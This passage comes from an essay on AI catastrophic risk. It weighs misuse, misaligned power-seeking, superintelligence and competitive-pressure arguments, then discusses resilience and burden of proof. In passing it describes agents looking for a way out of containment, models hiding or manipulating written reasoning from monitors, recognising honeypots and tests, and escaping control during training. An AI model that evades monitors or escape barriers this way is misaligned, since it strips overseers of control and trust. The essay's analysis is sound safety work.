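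AI's closest equivalent to a reactor's containment building is a set of barriers that work whatever the danger turns out to be: isolated test environments, tight limits on what agents may access, gradual release, and the ability to withdraw a model. These barriers are weaker than a containment building because a model is useful only if its output reaches the outside world, a developer that publishes the weights can't withdraw them, and agents can look for a way out, as OpenAI's did. Developers therefore need to test the barriers against their most capable models and repeat the tests whenever the models improve.

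## How much ignorance the argument for catastrophic risk needs

Developers will remain ignorant of some dangers, however well they search for unlisted ones and build barriers against them. How much this should worry us depends partly on how much ignorance the argument for catastrophic risk requires. The argument has at least four versions, and each requires ignorance of something different.

Each version appears below as numbered premises, with the premise that depends most on ignorance in bold. We can test the versions against two ideal remedies, exact bounds and a perfect knowledge inventory. Exact bounds mean that a developer knows precisely how capable its model is in every listed domain.

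### Misuse by people

Barnett and Thiergart's account of misuse gives an argument like this:

1. Some people want to cause a catastrophe but lack a skill they would need.
2. A model they can use supplies that skill for at least one route to catastrophe.
3. **The developer does not know about that route, so its tests and safeguards do not cover it.**
4. One of these people finds the route and follows it, and nobody stops them.

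The argument for catastrophic risk needs very little ignorance, because one missed route to catastrophe is enough. Collman and colleagues point out that in cybersecurity, covering 99% of the ways to attack a system can mean defending it successfully only 1% of the time.

But the argument works only if the developer knows less than the attacker about at least one route, since an attacker can't use a route that nobody has noticed. The attacker must also need the model. Barnett and Thiergart note that sophisticated attackers may find it easier to act directly than to work with a model no better than they are, unless it lets them automate a large-scale attack.

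Exact bounds would defeat this argument in the listed domains. If the model is too weak to help with a biological weapon, premise 2 is false for biological weapons. If it is strong enough, the developer knows this and can add safeguards or withhold the model. The argument still applies to unlisted hazards. An inventory would help with those, but only if reviewers recognise a dangerous entry before an attacker discovers what the model can do.

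### Misaligned systems acting on their own

The best-known careful version of the argument about misaligned systems comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier premises are true. In simplified form, by 2070:

1. People will be able to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research, and that make plans and understand what power would do for them (65%).
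2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. **It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).**
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
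6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, but Carlsmith considered the numbers uncertain. Low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 Carlsmith's own estimate had risen above 10%.

Ignorance matters in premise 3 because it allows an unsafe system to look safe. Carlsmith gives the example of a system trained to leave mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. It might learn to look for the exit or the arrow, and it would behave identically in training either way. If someone then moves the arrow, a system that learned to look for arrows will go to the wrong place. An inventory would record that the system can navigate mazes and recognise both exits and arrows, but not which of the two it pursues.

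The argument for catastrophic risk requires only that nobody knows what a system will aim for in some situation it meets after release. It could apply even if people knew everything the system is able to do, because they would still not know its propensities. Neither an inventory of what the system knows nor bounds on its dangerous capabilities provides that knowledge.

We can use Carlsmith's numbers to illustrate how much this knowledge might reduce the risk. Suppose people could see exactly what each system would aim for, so that only the most reckless developers deployed a dangerous one. If that lowered the probability of premise 4 from 65% to, say, 10%, the total risk would fall from about 5% to 0.8%. By contrast, an inventory of facts and skills would give us little reason to lower the probability of premise 4 at all.

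If exact bounds show that a model is far worse than the best humans at every task that brings power, premise 1 is false of that model and the argument does not yet apply to it. Bounds do not help once a model is good at such tasks, as GPT-6 Astra is at hacking. They may also come too late. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a powerful misaligned model could escape control during training or internal use. Developers hope that weaker "precursor" abilities will warn them before dangerous ones appear, but a single improvement in training could produce both at once.

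Measuring propensities directly is difficult, and in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought nobody had even a theoretical way to do it. Testers can set "honeypots", situations in which a model could do harm apparently unobserved. Barnett and Thiergart argue that these can reveal misalignment but never give robust evidence of alignment. This slightly understates the value of honeypots, because a model that does no harm in a thousand varied ones deserves more trust than one that does harm in ten. But the evidence gets weaker as models get better at recognising tests.

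OpenAI's chief scientist also thinks the central problem is what models aim for. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls alignment the core problem in AI research and stresses "value alignment", a model's ability to act on good principles even in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how models carry what they learn into new situations, so it relies heavily on monitoring them.

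Its main method is to monitor the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. If training rewards the result but never judges the written reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other models, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing down their reasoning.

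### Systems that outthink their testers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make a much more pessimistic argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work. As Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, their thesis applies to any superintelligence that people build with something like today's understanding of AI. Their reasoning is roughly this:

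1. **Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and do not understand them well enough to choose what they will want.**
2. A superintelligence grown in this way will therefore want things that are incompatible with human survival.
3. It will defeat any human attempt to stop it.
4. Someone will build one.

The argument's conclusion is that everyone will die. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control as the "one easy call" that Yudkowsky and Soares think we can make about superhuman AI.

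This argument depends on the ignorance described in premise 1, that developers don't know how to give a system the goals they intend. It doesn't depend on whether they know how a superintelligence would attack. Similarly, a beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can predict the result without being able to predict the moves. The book includes a story of how disaster might happen, but a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten notes that the story is only an example.

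That ignorance alone does not establish premise 2. *The Problem* (2025), an essay from MIRI, argues that most goals an artificial superintelligence could have would be very bad for us, so it is a mistake to treat good and bad outcomes as equally likely. Similarly, someone guessing the forgotten code to a safe does not have an even chance of opening it. But developers train systems to behave well and reject many that behave badly, rather than choosing goals at random, so Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that training will fail to produce acceptable goals.

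Carlsmith's argument shows how much depends on such further claims. Carlsmith also assumed that developers would not understand or directly control their systems' goals. Yet if we grant his first two premises, the remaining probabilities multiply to only about 10%, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as the default. Some of the gap exists because they have a more powerful system in mind. Most of the rest comes from how hard they think alignment is and how easily people would lose.

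Reviewers have objected to the same part of the case. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says that a superintelligence could probably kill us, but that the book does too little to defend other assumptions. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* is also sceptical.

Exact bounds could show that a model is not yet superintelligent, which would postpone this argument as they postpone Carlsmith's. An inventory would list what a system knows and can do but not what it wants, so it would only partly answer Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that nobody understands what is inside these systems. Some entries might also be too difficult for any human reviewer to understand. Carlsmith thinks that even people who understood how such a system works might still be unable to predict an agent much more sophisticated than themselves.

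### Developers who carry on

The last version doesn't require a superintelligence or an unlisted danger. It draws on Carlsmith's discussion of why people might deploy systems they have reason to fear:

1. Developers have strong reasons to keep building more capable systems, including profit, prestige and the need to keep up with rivals.
2. They will stop only if someone demonstrates the danger beyond dispute.
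3. **The evidence available before a catastrophe will always leave room for dispute.**
4. One of the systems they build will be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.

The argument for catastrophic risk needs only some remaining doubt, which can concern a danger on every company's list. Carlsmith compares the risk with climate change, which is still unsolved even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s.

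The argument may not even require uncertainty about whether a system is dangerous, since people might use one they knew to be dangerous. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees cleverer than people, which can design vaccines and win elections for whoever employs them but would seize power if they got the chance. During a pandemic, some people would want to use the chimpanzees even knowing this, and their rivals would feel pressure to do the same. Some AI developers already proceed despite a risk they acknowledge. Understanding AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as giving a 25% chance that things go "really really badly".

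Exact bounds would settle disputes about what models can do. Barnett and Thiergart think test results can give governments and companies a shared basis for decisions even when the results cannot guarantee safety. But people would then dispute whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI accepted that Astra had crossed the company's highest threshold for hacking and still released it, relying on safeguards. An inventory would likewise settle some questions of fact without changing anyone's incentives.

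OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 counts against premise 2. The company restricted Astra without waiting for proof that the model had a critical ability. It paused some training for two weeks, which according to Fortune (2026) was the first time it had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

However, the pause barely slowed OpenAI as a whole. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026) reports that in the week after the August restrictions, the computing power OpenAI allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the other models had been using about three times as much computing power as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2%. This is not a failure if OpenAI's aim was to contain one dangerous model.

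In September, three days after Astra's release, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki, one of the people in charge of the work, was warning about known problems and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. At a staff meeting, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the possibility of a joint pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement might be hard to reach. Altman also accepted that a greater focus on safety would have a downside, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

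So premise 2 is too strong as a claim about OpenAI, which slowed some of its work on suspicion alone. It is more plausible as a claim about the industry, because a company that slows down by itself gives its rivals an advantage, and a company that cannot afford to stop has a strong motive to find the evidence inconclusive. Collman and colleagues found that Anthropic had removed a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and that no other developer they examined had made such a promise.

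The table shows what each version needs and how it fares against the two remedies.

| Version | Least ignorance it needs | Would exact bounds on listed domains defeat it? | Would a perfect inventory defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by people | The developer misses one route that an attacker finds | In those domains only | Only if reviewers recognise the route |
| Misaligned systems | Nobody knows what a system will aim for in some new situation | No, but low bounds postpone it | No |
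| Systems that outthink their testers | Nobody knows how to give a system the intended goals | No, but low bounds postpone it | No |
| Developers who carry on | Some doubt about a known danger, or none | No, but they would settle some disputes | No, but it would settle some disputes |

An inventory would therefore do most against misuse, and much less against the arguments that depend on what systems want or how companies behave.

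### Unknown dangers in other technologies

One objection is that people could argue from unknown dangers against any technology. Nobody could have listed every way that railways, vaccines or mobile phones might do harm. If that had been reason enough not to develop them, we would have none of them.

The unlisted knowledge in a model might include the beginnings of a cure as well as hazards. Delay also has dangers. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI.

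Not knowing whether a catastrophe will happen doesn't make it likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model contains an unlisted hazard, a 1% chance that anyone or anything exploits it, and a 1% chance that society then fails to contain the harm. The chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 20,000. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher needs evidence that exploitation or failed containment is more likely than this. Pointing out that the hazard might exist doesn't provide that evidence.

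This objection defeats any argument from ignorance alone. The four arguments above also make claims about attackers, goals and incentives, so it doesn't defeat all of them. But their supporters still have to explain why ignorance should matter more for AI than for railways.

Part of the answer is that AI is unusually general. A bridge serves one purpose, and as Collman and colleagues observe, even a catastrophic failure in an ordinary construction project will not kill a billion people. A bridge's builders can be ignorant of a great deal and still know roughly how bad the worst outcome could be. According to *The Problem*, leading AI companies aim to build systems that can do anything a human can, which makes the worst outcome much harder to bound. Pachocki adds that a system can become very dangerous by surpassing people in enough areas, even if not in all of them.

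AI systems can act on their own. This difference from earlier technologies matters more than generality, which electricity and computers share. Carlsmith contrasts AI systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Engineers can make bridges and aircraft reliable partly because they understand the physics and partly because they could learn from earlier failures that did limited damage. They can't count on either advantage with a capable system that nobody fully understands and that can copy itself.

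Testing is also harder when the subject adapts to the test. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. Ofria's program measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to reproduce quickly only some of the time, so some passed.

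These organisms had no plans or understanding. Selection favoured those that passed the test and reproduced quickly afterwards. Bridges don't pose this risk, but AI systems might, because developers also select them by how they perform on tests. This is a good reason to give unknown dangers from autonomous AI more weight than unknown dangers from most technologies, though it doesn't establish how much more.

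The reply is weaker for misuse. The danger of people making weapons is already familiar from chemistry and biology, and it is harder to list with a model mainly because the model is so general. Pachocki expects misuse to become less of a separate case, because an agent trained to do harm may go further than its operator intended.

### Resilience instead of prediction

Some people accept that we are deeply ignorant about AI's future but don't conclude that developers should slow down. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should make society better at withstanding harm and recovering from it. They call this resilience and prefer it to policies that depend on predicting a particular catastrophe.

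Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a transformative technology that will spread gradually, as electricity did, because organisations need time to change how they work. They don't think anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They therefore favour measures that would help under many forecasts, such as stronger cybersecurity, better incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

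They also doubt that developers can make a model safe by controlling what it can do. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Email filters and browser warnings can work against the fraud whichever model wrote the message. By contrast, keeping powerful models in a few hands could fail completely if one model leaked, and would concentrate power in the meantime.

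This position works well for hazards that nobody has listed. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week is better protected against a computer failure, whether the cause is a criminal, a rogue agent or spilled coffee. Resilience also helps with the argument about developers who carry on, since it can reduce the harm even if no company agrees to stop.

But resilience is least convincing against the arguments of Carlsmith and of Yudkowsky and Soares, because both end in a loss from which people could not recover. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such outcomes are speculative, and that a system's dangerous faults would probably appear in minor uses before anyone trusted it with important ones. They would use ordinary controls, such as monitoring and limits on access, to keep people in charge.

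Carlsmith agrees that developers will have to fix obvious faults, since a household robot that kills cats won't sell. The disagreement is about faults that don't appear early. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to give fewer warnings because they will be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will notice. The Hugging Face breach gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, since the agents' faults came to light while the damage was limited. It also shows that an early warning helps only if the people who see it understand and act on it.

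The speed of adoption also matters, because gradual adoption would give institutions time to adapt. Inside AI companies, adoption has been fast. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's research agents worked fewer total hours than its human researchers before June 2026, but by mid-August were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Hours are a poor measure of results, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human help. Still, if this pace spreads to other fields, society will have less time to become resilient than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Pachocki describes a "narrow window" in which to secure critical computer systems with the best available models.

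### Who has to prove what

People with the same evidence can disagree about what to do because they disagree about who has the burden of proof. Under US law, a company that wants to sell a plant extract as a new drug must first show that it is safe and effective, but it can usually sell the same extract as a dietary supplement unless regulators show that it is unsafe. If nobody knows whether the extract is safe, the company can't sell it as a drug but can usually sell it as a supplement.

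Suppose the evidence shows only that the chance of catastrophe from a new model is between 0.01% and 5%, and everyone agrees that 1% would be too high. That evidence can't establish whether the risk is above or below 1%, so the developer can go ahead if critics have to show that it is above, but must wait if the developer has to show that it is below.

The burden should depend on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that a release leads to catastrophe, B the benefit if it doesn't, and L the loss if it does. The release is worthwhile on average if (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which means that

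p < B / (B + L)

If a catastrophe would cause a loss 999 times the benefit, its probability p must be below 0.1% for the expected benefit to exceed the expected loss. A developer that can only place p between 0.01% and 5% hasn't met that standard.

Waiting may also be dangerous, for instance because a careless rival gets ahead or defenders lack good tools. If waiting carries a chance r of an equally bad catastrophe, the condition becomes

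p < (B + rL) / (B + L)

If r is 1% and the loss and benefit stay the same, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Pachocki's point about defence can therefore justify accepting more risk, but only if someone can show that waiting is that dangerous. A developer that dismisses p by claiming ignorance can't treat r as well known.

There is a good case for putting most of the burden on developers, because they have the models, the test results and the records of what went wrong, and they profit from releasing the models. The burden should be heavier for actions they can't undo, such as publishing a model's weights, than for a limited release they can withdraw.

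OpenAI has accepted this burden in one important setting. When its monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pachocki wants something similar for whole models, with compulsory safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

The 30-minute rule works because an alert gives staff something specific to investigate, which an unlisted danger does not. If a developer had to prove that no unlisted dangers existed, it could never release anything. Collman and colleagues more reasonably require developers to estimate the total risk, including the catch-all, and stop if it exceeds the expected benefits. A developer could be ignorant of a great deal and still meet that standard, if it had evidence that its ignorance was unlikely to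 be disastrous.
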